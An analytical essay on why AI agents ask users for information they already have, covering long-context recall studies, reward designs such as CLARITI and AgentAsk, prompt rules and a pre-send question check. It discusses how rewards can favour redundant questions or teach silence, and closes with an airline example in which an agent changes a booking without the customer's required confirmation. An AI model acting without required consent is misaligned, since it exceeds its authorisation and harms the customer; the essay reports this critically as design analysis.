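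Newer models have largely solved the simplest version of the problem, finding one fact. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) counted an answer as correct only if the model also identified the supporting evidence. Gemini 3 Flash scored 100% at every length up to a million characters (very roughly 250,000 tokens). At the maximum length, GPT-5 scored 94% and GPT-4.1 81%.

A harder test from OpenAI hides eight similar items in a long conversation and requires the model to retrieve a particular one. *Long Context Benchmarks*, a March 2026 blog post, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at a million tokens, Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5%, and GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% between 512,000 and a million. The programmer Simon Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% in the same range and 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. A developer therefore cannot assume that a diagnosis of one model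 applies to its successor.

The format of the text also affects recall. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Claude Haiku's recall at 128,000 tokens fell to 38.3% when the input was plain text, but stayed between 82% and 87% in the three other formats. So an agent that reads raw logs may miss facts that it would find in a structured file of the same length.

Models still have trouble when they must combine several facts. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* reports larger drops on such questions, even for models that find single facts almost perfectly. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and others, mostly on inputs of 128,000 tokens. Several did well at first, but every model's performance fell sharply as the tasks became harder.

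Some redundant questions ask for something that the context only implies. A current model will probably find "exit code 1" in a long log. It is more likely to miss the answer when one file gives the Python version and another records an upgrade. An agent that asks for the version in that situation may well have a reading problem.

### Facts given over several turns

Models have trouble with earlier turns even in much shorter conversations. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces that a simulated user revealed one message at a time. In one, a school arithmetic problem, the user first asks how long a boy will take to make his snowballs, then says in later messages that he makes 20 an hour, that he needs 60 and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

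Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores averaged 39% lower than when models received the whole instruction at once. Models that received all the reworded pieces in one message kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording did not cause the drop. The researchers also tested restating the facts, using two models and four of the tasks.

| What the model receives | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
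|---|---|---|
| The whole instruction at once | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, with every earlier piece repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then all the pieces again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Repeating all the facts in a final message is much like quoting the right line in the diagnostic procedure. It recovers about half of the loss for each model, though some of that gain may come from the extra attempt at answering. The other half remains even though every fact is in the latest message, so the models are very unlikely to have missed them. Laban and colleagues observed that models propose a solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely on their own wrong answers.

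Li, Li and colleagues tested how much those earlier answers mattered by keeping the user's messages and replacing the model's replies with "Acknowledged". This raised the final score by an average of 2.7 points out of 100 across 2,973 conversations. In a smaller set of 264, the gain was 6.9 points with the short replacement and 6.8 with one as long as the original replies, so length explains very little of the harm. The average gain is small, but among 157 failed conversations with pass-or-fail tasks, replacing a single reply turned 48.4% into successes. The researchers tried several replacements in each conversation, so a few of those successes may be luck.

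When an agent asks a redundant question, its own earlier messages are therefore worth checking. If it wrote "I don't have your Python version yet" and the user then gave the version, the old sentence could lead the agent to ask again. None of these studies tests that case, but a developer could test it by replacing the sentence and replaying the turn.

Newer models do somewhat better. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the drop in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33% when Laban's team repeated the experiment with models from GPT-5 onward. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%.

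A similar drop occurs in conversations based on real patients' questions. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. Follow-up questions may be harder, so these figures are weaker evidence of a context problem than results from an experiment that gives the same facts in different ways.

### From missed facts to questions

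No published study appears to have measured, in the same runs, whether an agent could find a fact and whether it asked the user for it. The link between failures to use context and redundant questions is therefore an inference. It assumes that an agent that misses a fact will notice that it lacks the fact and ask for it, which is doubtful. The models that Laban and colleagues studied often made an assumption and answered, so a missed fact may well produce more wrong guesses than questions.

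*PersonaCUABench* is the closest study of what the newest models ask about. Li, Cao and colleagues used simulated people to rewrite 74 web tasks in their own words, sometimes leaving out requirements, and let nine models ask up to five questions per run. Of the 609 questions the models asked, 24% were about a requirement the person had left out, 53% were about one already stated, and 23% were not about any requirement.

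The 53% includes requests for confirmation, so it doesn't measure how often agents asked redundant questions. On tasks such as booking or sending, agents asked something in 78% of runs, mostly to confirm, when the user wanted to review the work first, and in 16% when the user wanted them to go ahead.

The agents seldom ignored stated requirements altogether. Of 1,230 runs that scored worse than the original request, only 2.1% did so mainly because the agent never acted on a stated requirement. In 59.9%, the agent acted on what the user had said but got something wrong.

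GPT-6 Astra is very good at finding facts, but it asked questions even on tasks that only required looking things up. It did so in 23.0% of runs with a rewritten request and in 21.1% (8 of 38) with the benchmark's full instruction, which left it less to ask about. That looks more like habit than poor reading, although 38 runs is a small sample. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 asked nothing when they had the full instruction.

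Suppose an agent asks for a stated fact in a share *r* of cases and fails to find the fact in a share *m* of the same cases. Even if every miss led to a question, misses could explain at most *m* ÷ *r* of the redundant questions.

GPT-6 Astra missed 3.7% of items in the longest version of OpenAI's test. If we use its 21.1% asking rate as *r*, missed facts would explain at most about 18% of its questions. If only half of those questions concerned stated facts, the limit would rise to 35%. These figures come from different tasks, so they only give a sense of scale. GPT-5.4 missed 63.4% of items at similar lengths, which is higher than any plausible asking rate, so missed facts could account for every redundant question it asks in a very long job.

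## Rewarding questions only when the answer is missing

A developer can discourage redundant questions during training by making the reward depend on what the agent has already read as well as what the user knows. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues built such a reward because their fine-tuned model kept asking about details already in the bug report. Training with this reward produced CLARITI.

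### The four stages

A judge model scores each set of questions on four properties, in a fixed order.

| Stage | Score | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | 1 − redundant questions ÷ all questions | 0.5 |
| Diversity | 1 − similar questions ÷ all questions | 0.5 |
| Answerability | answerable questions ÷ all questions | None |
| Task relevance | average weight of the questions' subjects | None |

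For a set that reaches both minimums, the reward is the plain average of the four:

reward = ¼ × (non-redundancy + diversity + answerability + relevance).

A set of questions that misses the minimum for one stage earns nothing from later stages. The paper's main text gives such a set a reward of zero, but the appendix could mean that it keeps the credit from the stage it failed. The difference is small, since a set with two redundant questions out of three would keep a quarter of 1/3, or about 0.08.

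Non-redundancy comes first because redundant questions would otherwise raise the answerability score.

For diversity, the judge counts questions that resemble another in the same set or one in the last two sets it stored. This catches rephrased duplicates and stock questions that would suit any report, but it can also count against a good question. If two reports in a row lack the Python version, the judge may count the second request for it as a repeat.

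The relevance weights come from the 700 shortened reports that the coding agent tried to solve without help. The researchers fitted statistical models that predict success from the kinds of information a report contains, and measured how much each kind contributed to the prediction. Error information had the highest weight (1.0), followed by implementation details (0.60), software versions (0.59), expected behaviour (0.58), steps to reproduce the fault (0.42) and external references (0.23). The paper also prints a second set of weights that ranks some of the lower categories differently, but only the weights given here come close to reproducing its relevance scores. The ranking is uncertain because the margins of error overlap.

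### What one redundant question costs

Each question contributes to both the non-redundancy score and the answerability score. A redundant question moves the two scores in opposite directions, so they have to be added to see the net effect.

| Question | Non-redundancy | Answerability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Redundant | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unanswerable | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The sum of the two scores is the average of these totals over the set. A redundant question therefore counts the same as an unanswerable one.

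Suppose a set has *n* questions, none of them redundant and *k* of them answerable, and the model adds one redundant question. Non-redundancy falls from 1 to n ÷ (n + 1), a change of −1 ÷ (n + 1). Answerability rises from k ÷ n to (k + 1) ÷ (n + 1), a change of (n − k) ÷ [n(n + 1)]. Together they change by

−k ÷ [n(n + 1)].

If the model has asked two questions, one of them answerable, the extra question lowers non-redundancy from 1 to 2/3 and raises answerability from 1/2 to 2/3. The sum falls from 3/2 to 4/3, a loss of 1/6, as the formula gives for n = 2 and k = 1. After the division by four, the extra question lowers the model's reward by about 0.04. Under the answerability score alone, it would have added 1/6 before the division, so the first stage does reverse the incentive.

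But it does so only weakly, and not at all when k is 0. If a model has found nothing useful to ask, adding a question whose answer it has just read doesn't lower its score on these two terms.

The relevance score can even tip the balance the other way. Let m be the average weight of the existing questions and w the weight of the redundant one. If the new question doesn't affect the diversity score, the four scores together change by

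[(w − m) − k ÷ n] ÷ (n + 1).

So the redundant question increases the total reward when w − m is larger than the share of existing questions that are answerable. For example, a set might have two questions about reproducing the fault, one of them answerable, each with a weight of 0.42. Adding "What exit code does the build return?", which is about the error and has a weight of 1.0, raises relevance by 0.19 and lowers the other terms by a total of 0.17. On the researchers' test reports, CLARITI's questions had an average weight of 0.622 and 37.3% of them were answerable. For a set with those averages, adding a redundant question about the error would leave the total reward roughly unchanged.

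The researchers' label for an answerable question requires that the shortened report lacks the answer, but the training score drops that condition. Subtracting the number of redundant questions from the number of answerable ones in the training score would close this gap, because a redundant question would then get no credit in either term. Adding one to the set of two would lower the score by 1/2 instead of 1/6, and would still lower it when k is 0. Nobody seems to have tried this, though it would need no extra computation because the judge already produces both counts.

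### Half-redundant sets and empty sets

The minimum of 0.5 rejects sets in which most questions are redundant, but a set that is exactly half redundant passes, so a model with three good questions could add three redundant ones and still pass. A set of one answerable and one redundant question scores 0.5 for non-redundancy and 1 for answerability, the same total as a set of one answerable and one unanswerable question. A single question has to be new, because a redundant one scores 0.

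The formulas are undefined for a set with no questions, since every score divides by the number of questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues don't give a rule for this case, and the choice of rule matters a good deal. Three possible rules can be compared with a set of unanswerable questions that are neither redundant nor similar and have an average weight of 0.6, which earns (1 + 1 + 0 + 0.6) ÷ 4 = 0.65.

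- If an empty set earns 0, silence can at best tie with a set that fails a check.
- If it gets full marks for non-redundancy and diversity and none for the rest, it earns 0.5. Silence then beats asking only when the model's sets fail often. If its passing sets earn 0.65, they would have to make up less than about 77% of its attempts.
- If it earns 1, the model should never ask anything, and CLARITI plainly didn't learn that.

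Under either of the first two rules, a model that can think only of unanswerable questions will usually score higher by asking them than by staying silent, so anyone who reuses this reward should choose the score for silence deliberately.

### Training and results

The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares the eight sets of questions that the model writes for each report, so it needs no second model to estimate how good a set should be. A separate penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started. Over about 200 steps, the average reward rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.6.

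Vijayvargiya and colleagues then tested CLARITI on 250 shortened reports from other software projects. GPT-5 answered the questions from the full report, and the same coding agent attempted every repair. The last column below is the number of questions multiplied by the share that were answerable.

| Source of the questions | Reports solved | Questions per report | Answerable share | Answerable questions per report |
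|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 | | |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 33.9% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 36.9% | 1.9 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37.3% | 1.1 |
| CLARITI, no answerability stage | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34.1% | 0.9 |
| CLARITI, no relevance stage | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39.0% | 0.9 |
| None, but the agent has the full report | 41.6% | 0 | | |

CLARITI solved about as many reports as GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions. It solved three more, but that difference is well within chance, since each percentage has a margin of error of about six points. The researchers say it reached 88% of the success rate with full reports, but that figure includes the reports the agent could solve without any questions. The missing information lowered the success rate by 19.2 points. CLARITI's questions recovered 14.4 of those points, or 75%, and GPT-5's recovered 69%.

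CLARITI asked about 21 questions for each additional report the agent solved, compared with 39 for GPT-5 and 72 for GPT-5 Nano.

CLARITI obtained fewer missing facts per report than GPT-5, so the facts it did obtain were probably more useful. The relevance weights are a likely reason. CLARITI asked about error information in 26.4% of its questions, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5. GPT-5 more often asked how to reproduce the fault.

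### What the ablations leave open

Removing the answerability stage to test its contribution lowered success by 12.4 points, almost to the level of asking no questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions are actively harmful because they clutter the agent's context.

That explanation doesn't fit all of the numbers. The share of answerable questions barely changed, from 37.3% to 34.1%. GPT-5 Nano had about the same share, asked twice as many questions, and still helped the agent a good deal. The version without the relevance stage also got about 0.9 answers per report, yet the agent solved 32.0% with its questions. Each version probably comes from a single training run, and an unlucky run could explain part of the drop. The loss from removing the relevance stage, 12 reports out of 250, could be chance.

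The bigger gap for redundant questions is the lack of a published ablation of the non-redundancy stage, so it isn't clear whether that stage helped the agent solve more reports.

The paper doesn't give a redundancy rate for the finished models either. For both CLARITI and GPT-5, about 63% of the questions were not answerable, and an unknown share of those were redundant. CLARITI therefore asked at most 1.9 redundant questions per report, and GPT-5 at most 3.2.

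The question counts are also not fully comparable, because only CLARITI's prompt allowed asking no questions. CLARITI's training also capped each set of questions at 256 tokens, or roughly 190 words, which may have discouraged long lists.

The agent asks all its questions in one round before starting work, so the results don't show whether it would later forget replies or overlook files. A developer could extend the reward to later rounds by checking each question against everything the agent has read by then. The simulated user is also more patient and better informed than many real users, because it can look up the answer in the full report every time. The researchers add that CLARITI is worse than GPT-5 at spotting gaps that only someone who understands the code would notice.

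### A fixed cost per question

A cheaper remedy is to charge for every question and leave the model to work out which ones are worth it. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, used the reward

answer score − α × questions − β × words in the answer.

Asking a question increases the agent's expected reward if it raises the expected answer score by more than the penalty α. A redundant question should not raise the score, so any penalty above zero discourages it without a judge having to identify it as redundant.

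The researchers trained Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, with the values of α and β in its prompt. They scored answers out of 100 and drew α at random from 0, 2 and 20. The model learned to ask less often when the penalty for asking was larger. On AmbigQA, a set of trivia questions that often have several readings, it asked in 54.8% of conversations when there was no penalty, 42.7% when each question lost it 2 points and 18.3% when each lost it 20.

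Telling a model the penalty for asking works less reliably than this training. Without the training, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often as the penalty rose, in 23.6% of conversations at a penalty of 0 and 49.6% at 20. Gemini 3 Flash asked less often, dropping from 33.9% to 22.4%.

The trained model still asked many questions about clear requests. On PACIFIC, the set of questions about financial documents that Li and colleagues also used, it asked on 42.9% of ambiguous requests and 20.6% of clear ones, up from 18.0% and 4.8% before training. Part of the reason is that when α is 0, there is no penalty for a needless question, and even a near-optimal policy that Berant and colleagues picked in hindsight asked on 15.6% of clear requests. A developer who wants fewer redundant questions should exclude zero from the range of penalties.

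The right penalty for asking a question depends heavily on the task. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, trained a shopping assistant to work out which item in a scene a customer means. The assistant earns 1 for the right item, loses 1 for a wrong one and loses 0.1 for each question, with at most three questions. Asking about the same attribute again reveals nothing and still loses 0.1. If two jackets remain, guessing has an expected reward of 0, while asking a question that tells them apart and then answering earns 0.9.

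With that penalty, a question is worth asking if it raises the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points. CLARITI's three questions raised the agent's success rate by 14.4 points, an average of 4.8 each. A penalty that is trivial for someone choosing between jackets would therefore make the average CLARITI question a slight loss, and a model that followed the incentive would start to drop good questions along with redundant ones.

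A small penalty is also hard for the model to learn from when results vary a lot. Suppose solving a report earns a reward of 1, the agent solves 37% of them, and a redundant question subtracts 0.05. It would take more than 700 attempts with the question and as many without it to distinguish the penalty clearly from chance. A judge that labels the question redundant gives the same information immediately.

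Khebour and Krishnaswamy make the learning problem easier by separating the decision to ask from the wording of the question. In their system, BACE, a fixed language model writes one candidate question and one candidate answer, and a small trained component chooses between them. That component receives a list of the items still possible, an estimate of how far the question would narrow the list, and a marker for whether the assistant has already asked about the same attribute. It can therefore reject a repeated question before the customer sees it. In their tests, BACE chose the best number of questions more consistently than a model trained with GRPO. The approach depends on listing the possible answers, which is easy for jackets in a shop and much harder for causes of a software fault.

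Discounting later rewards, as in the training of the household robot, also indirectly penalizes questions. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) uses this penalty to stop a model from asking questions forever. A redundant question is penalized in a successful conversation because it delays a large reward, but it goes unpenalized in a conversation that earns nothing.

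### Complete tasks and direct penalties

The researchers trained CLARITI only on reports with something missing, so it never saw a case where it should ask no questions, and they did not test it on complete reports. Even if the training had included complete reports, the published reward might not have taught the model to ask nothing. Every question about a complete report is redundant or unanswerable. Redundant sets fail the first check, but a varied set of unanswerable questions still earns around 0.65, so the model would learn to ask those unless asking none earned more.

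Other researchers do mix complete tasks into training. Berant and colleagues used equal numbers of clear and ambiguous requests from PACIFIC, and one clear request for every two ambiguous ones from AmbigQA. In the shopping data of Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 7,405 of 11,082 training cases need no question.

If too many tasks are complete, though, the assistant rarely sees why another question might be worth asking. Only 162 of those shopping cases need three questions, so the researchers created 18,600 more shopping cases by changing which items were possible in real scenes and which one the customer wanted. They used these only for the initial fine-tuning and ran the reinforcement learning on real cases.

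Including complete tasks in training helps only if the reward treats them differently from incomplete ones. Li and colleagues do this by penalizing questions about clear requests, though their penalty doesn't cover redundant questions about ambiguous requests. Their model asked questions on 26.0% of clear requests in PACIFIC, which uses financial documents, but on only 5.6% of questions from TriviaQA and 9.4% from NQ Open, two sets of ordinary trivia questions that it had not trained on. Something went wrong on the financial documents, but the penalty evidently didn't produce a model that asks all the time.

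Training can also penalise redundant questions. *IntentRL* (2026) trains an agent to find out what a user wants before it starts a long research report. Its reward includes one penalty for repeating an earlier question and another for restating the user's request without gaining information. A program finds the repeats by comparing numerical representations of the sentences' meaning, and a language model identifies the restatements.

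That second method is fast, but Vijayvargiya and colleagues avoided it because they expected errors on technical questions. For example, "Which version of Python?" and "Which version of Sphinx?" have nearly the same wording but ask for different facts.

### AgentAsk and the limit on frequent questions

AgentAsk, a system by Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), puts its questions to other agents. In a multi-agent system, several language models divide up a task and pass messages to each other, and a detail one model omits can spoil all the later work. AgentAsk checks each message in transit and decides whether to ask a short question and which agent to ask.

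Its reward gives 1 for a question if no further clarification is needed afterwards, −1 if more is needed, and 0 for not asking. On top of this comes what the researchers call a parsimony term:

−λ × max(c − 1, 0),

where c is the number of recent questions and λ sets the size of the penalty. The first question within the window is free, and the charge grows with each one after that.

When the researchers removed the parsimony term in one set of programming tasks, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 81.3%. The running time that AgentAsk added rose from 3% to 18%, and the computing cost it added rose from 7.7% to 9.6%. Accuracy also fell in all 14 other combinations of system and benchmark they tried, though the computing cost went down in four. Limiting questions therefore seems to have improved accuracy as well as saving time.

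AgentAsk's reward does little to discourage redundant questions specifically. If a message already contains everything the next agent needs, nothing will be left to clarify after a question about it, so AgentAsk earns 1 for asking, when it would have earned 0 for letting the message through. The parsimony term keeps AgentAsk from doing this at every message, but it treats a useful second question and a redundant one the same way. Because the questions interrupt a program, the measurements cover time and computing power but not a person's patience.

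### Do penalties just teach the model to keep quiet?

The main objection to all of these penalties is that the safest way to avoid them is to ask nothing. GRPO makes this worse because it learns from differences within a group of attempts. If none of the eight attempts contains a question, the model gets no evidence that a question would have helped, and it may never start asking again. Li and colleagues point out the same weakness in their information-gain reward, which can score only the questions the model asks. Their model rarely asked when only the final answer was rewarded, even without a penalty for asking.

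Zhao and colleagues penalise an early answer more heavily than a useless question. This discourages agents from staying silent when they should ask, but it can also make a useless question the better choice.

CLARITI asked more questions overall after reinforcement learning than before. Its reward penalizes the share of questions that are bad rather than the total number, so it does not discourage a good question, however many have already been asked.

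In one published case, though, CLARITI asked nothing about a Matplotlib report (matplotlib-26208) on which neither GPT-5 nor GPT-5 Nano asked an answerable question. Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that asking nothing was better here, because poor questions would have taken up the user's time without recovering any information. They suggest that CLARITI's silence is a by-product of the penalties for poor questions, and don't claim that it learned a rule about when to abstain.

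Asking nothing was probably better than asking what the other two models asked, but whether it was the right choice is less clear. The researchers had removed at least one kind of information from every test report, so the full Matplotlib report could very likely have answered some question that all three models missed. The researchers don't report whether the agent went on to solve the problem in this report. The paper also has no rule for scoring an empty set of questions, so its formulas don't show how strongly the training favoured silence.

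One example can't show whether CLARITI recognises when it has nothing useful to ask or sometimes just overlooks missing information. Running it on complete and shortened versions of the same reports would help to distinguish these explanations. If it checks its context, the share of reports on which it asks no questions should be much higher for the complete versions. Similar shares for both would suggest that it has only learned to avoid penalties.

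## Preventing redundant questions in a deployed agent

Most developers build agents on a model that another company trained, so they cannot change its reward, but they can change its instructions and the software around it. The easiest measure is to add a few lines to the prompt, and the hardest is to change how the agent stores a long session. Developers can find out which measures are worth trying by replaying some of the agent's redundant questions, as described above, since better instructions do little for an agent whose software deleted the information.

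### What the model's developer already asks of it

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) states that the company trains its model Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks. It also reports that in 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, Claude stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to Cosmic, a software vendor, Claude asked in 16.4% of turns (stretches of work between two stops) on the most complex tasks, and users interrupted it in 7.1%.

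| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Anthropic concedes that Claude may ask unnecessary questions but doesn't count them. Any of these rows could include some. The requests for test results look the most avoidable, because a coding agent can often run the test itself. Some requests for approval may also be unnecessary, because Claude Code's default settings already make the user approve each action. A user who answers "Shall I run the tests?" in the chat may then have to approve the same command again. Claude sorted the reasons itself. The data end in early 2026, so newer models may behave differently.

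In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) wanted the assistant to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the guideline in a February 2025 edition as "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". If an agent writes "I'm using Python 3.9, as in your log" instead of asking which version to use, the user can correct it, and the agent doesn't have to wait for a reply.

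OpenAI introduced the current edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. A new subsection, "consider context carefully", covers how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people want (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). This comes close to requiring a model to use what the user has already supplied. Mowshowitz compared the editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged them similar in practice, so the older advice on questions probably still describes what OpenAI wants. But OpenAI cautions that its models in use do not yet fully reflect the document (quoted in KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026), so developers have good reason to add a more specific rule.

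### Instructions on when to ask

The experiment with the busy executive showed that a sentence about the user can change how often an agent asks. Pu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on shortened MCP-Atlas tasks 300 times for each description of the user. The table's gain column shows how far the average checkpoint score rose above 39.3%, the average when the agent couldn't ask anything.

| How the prompt described the user | Questions | Gain from asking, in points |
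|---|---|---|
| Very busy, not to be disturbed | 124 | 16.7 |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Sitting with the agent, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |

Describing the user as busy removed 62 questions and lowered performance by 6.6 points, or about one point for every nine questions. The remaining 124 questions raised performance by one point for every seven. The removed questions were therefore nearly as useful as the ones that remained, so the wording did not remove mainly redundant ones. When the user was described as waiting, the agent asked 80 more questions than when the user was not described, but performance rose by only 2.3 points. With 300 trials, a gain of that size could be chance.

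Whether the busy wording is worth using depends on how much an interruption disrupts the user. Across 300 trials, 6.6 points equals about 20 completed tasks, or roughly a third of a task for each of the 62 questions. If partial progress has proportional value, the wording is worthwhile only when avoiding one interruption is worth more to the user than a third of a finished task. That may be true for a surgeon between operations, but it seems unlikely for most office work. By the same arithmetic, inviting the extra 80 questions is worthwhile only if avoiding an interruption is worth less than about 9% of a finished task.

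Sonnet was selective about which questions it cut. When the user was busy, it asked 0.22 questions per trial on benign tasks, where agents succeed without the missing detail. Those tasks made up a fifth of the trials but accounted for only about 13 of the 124 questions. At the other extreme, it asked 0.99 questions per trial when the detail was critical and the user was waiting.

None of the three descriptions mentions looking for the answer first. The busy one permits a question only if going ahead without an answer "would lead to a factual failure", and has the agent assume minor details. This changes how readily the agent asks, but an agent that has overlooked an exit code will still think it needs one. Instructions aimed at redundant questions have to mention the context, for example:

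> Before you ask the user anything, look for the answer in the task, the conversation and the files you can open. If you find it, use it and say where it came from. If two sources disagree, name both and ask which is right. Ask for permission before doing anything you can't undo, unless the user has already given it.

The nearest published equivalent is the prompt in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*. A separate model, the clarifier, reads the history after each tool call by a customer-service agent. It must answer "NO", or "YES" with one concise question about what the user wants. The prompt also has the two bans mentioned earlier, on repeated questions and on questions that tools could answer.

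The clarifier still asked many questions under these rules. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, averaged 4.2 questions per task with this prompt until training reduced that to 1.3. Larger untrained models asked between 2.7 and 5.1. The researchers don't report how many of these questions broke the rules, so the prompt may have prevented repeats but still allowed many other needless questions. The untrained small model's questions didn't help the agent, which completed 14.9% of tasks with them and 15.4% without. With the trained model's questions, it completed 17.8%.

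A hard limit on the number of questions is just as easy to add, but it is easily set too low. In the same study, allowing up to two questions per task shortened the conversations without raising the success rate. Success rose with larger limits, from about 15% to more than 21%, then levelled off or fell. A limit is useful for stopping an agent stuck in a loop of questions, but it counts redundant and useful questions alike. An agent that reaches the limit by asking for facts it already has can't then ask for the one it is missing.

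### Reading before asking

If an agent searches before it asks, the user's answer may come too late to help. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly an answer loses its value. They took 84 of the shortened tasks made by Pu and colleagues, disabled the question tool, and supplied the missing detail in a user message at a chosen point in the run. They set that point as a percentage of the number of actions the same model needed when given the full task.

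The clearest results come from MCP-Atlas. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded when details were missing about the goal (what to produce) or the input (which data to use).

| When the detail arrived | Goal | Input |
|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
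| Never | 40% | 33% |

Clarifying the goal early in a task helped almost as much as stating it from the start, but by 70% of the way through, an answer no longer helped. In one example, the user wants a file for spreadsheet analysis but doesn't name a format, and the models default to JSON, a format for exchanging data between programs. If they learn 10% of the way through that the user wants a CSV file, which a spreadsheet opens directly, they produce one. If they learn halfway through, two of the three models have already built their work around JSON and have to discard several steps.

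The results for input are less clear. Gulati and colleagues conclude that these details stay useful until about halfway, but the table covers only 28 combinations of task and model, so the difference between 36% and 33% is about one case. They also write in their summary that a clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. That is true for input given at the 90% mark on MCP-Atlas, but not in general. On software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro, agents that learned the goal at the 90% mark succeeded in 71% of cases, compared with 46% for agents that never learned it.

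These figures measure how much an answer helps once the agent has it. The agents couldn't ask questions, so the experiment can't show how many early questions would have been about something in an unopened file. The researchers name that as the risk of asking too early, and their results suggest how to limit it. MCP-Atlas runs took between 6 and 20 actions, so the 10% mark came after one or two. In that time an agent can read the request properly and perhaps open one obvious file before asking about the goal, but it can't explore a whole project.

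Questions about inputs can wait longer, because exploring often answers them. When a request mentions "the customer database" without naming the table, an agent can list the tables and find the right one, and this exploration seldom has to be undone. In the simulated office, none of the actions in the first 10% of a run were wasted, since opening a browser and finding the right page are necessary whatever the user wants. When the detail arrived at the 90% mark, 21.7% of actions were wasted. On MCP-Atlas the wasted share was already 38.4% at the start, but Gulati and colleagues count every action that doesn't appear in the fully informed run as wasted, including exploration that taught the agent something.

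A sensible rule is therefore to let the agent read freely but have it settle any open question about the goal before it changes anything. Software can enforce this more easily than a limit set as a percentage of the run, because nobody knows in advance how long a run will be. The models in the study did not follow this rule on their own. In 300 office sessions with a question tool, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Pu and colleagues had found much higher rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same benchmark, with the same hint that information might be missing. The 300 sessions used only seven underlying tasks, which may explain the difference, but the difference is a good reason for developers to measure their own agent.

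Software can also help enforce the search. The question tool in the timing study has an optional field for background. A developer could add a required field for where the agent looked, then check it against the log of files opened and searches run, since a model can fill in the field without having looked anywhere. If the log shows no search, the tool would return the question with a request to look first.

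### Checking a question before it is sent

An agent can search for information and miss it, or find it and ask anyway. A pre-send check catches both errors by holding each question until a model has tried to answer it from the agent's context.

1. The software intercepts the question and saves the agent's context.
2. A model tries to answer each part of the question from that text. It must quote the words that settle the answer, or reply "not found".
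3. If it finds an answer, the software gives the agent the quotation and its location, and the user never sees the question. Otherwise the question goes out.
4. The agent may submit a blocked question once more with a reason, such as a second file that gives a different value.

This check uses only the context half of the labelling method described earlier, because the other half requires a copy of what the user knows, which the software doesn't have. It adds one model call per question, which is little compared with a run of dozens of actions. The agent's own model can run the check if the agent mostly asks from habit. If the model tends to miss facts in long inputs, it will probably miss some of them here too, and a search step or a stronger model is worth using.

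This example adapts a case from the information-gain study, with some details invented. A customer gives a reservation number and asks an airline's agent for a cabin upgrade, adding that they can spend "up to $600". The agent looks up the price, which is $480. The airline requires the customer's explicit confirmation before any change to a booking.

| Draft question | What the check finds | Result | Correct? |
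|---|---|---|---|
| What is your reservation number? | The number, in the customer's first message | Blocked | Yes |
| Is the $600 for the upgrade alone or the whole trip? | Nothing that settles it | Sent | Yes |
| The upgrade costs $480. Shall I go ahead? | The request for an upgrade, and "up to $600" | Blocked | No |

The airline requires a "yes" from a customer who has seen the price, and this customer had not seen it when they wrote. The last verdict looks reasonable only because the customer asked for the upgrade and the price is within the limit. After the block, the agent takes the old request as consent and changes the booking. In the original case, which had no check, the agent broke the same rule by carrying out the upgrade before asking about the budget. A check that treats confirmations like any other question would make that mistake routine.

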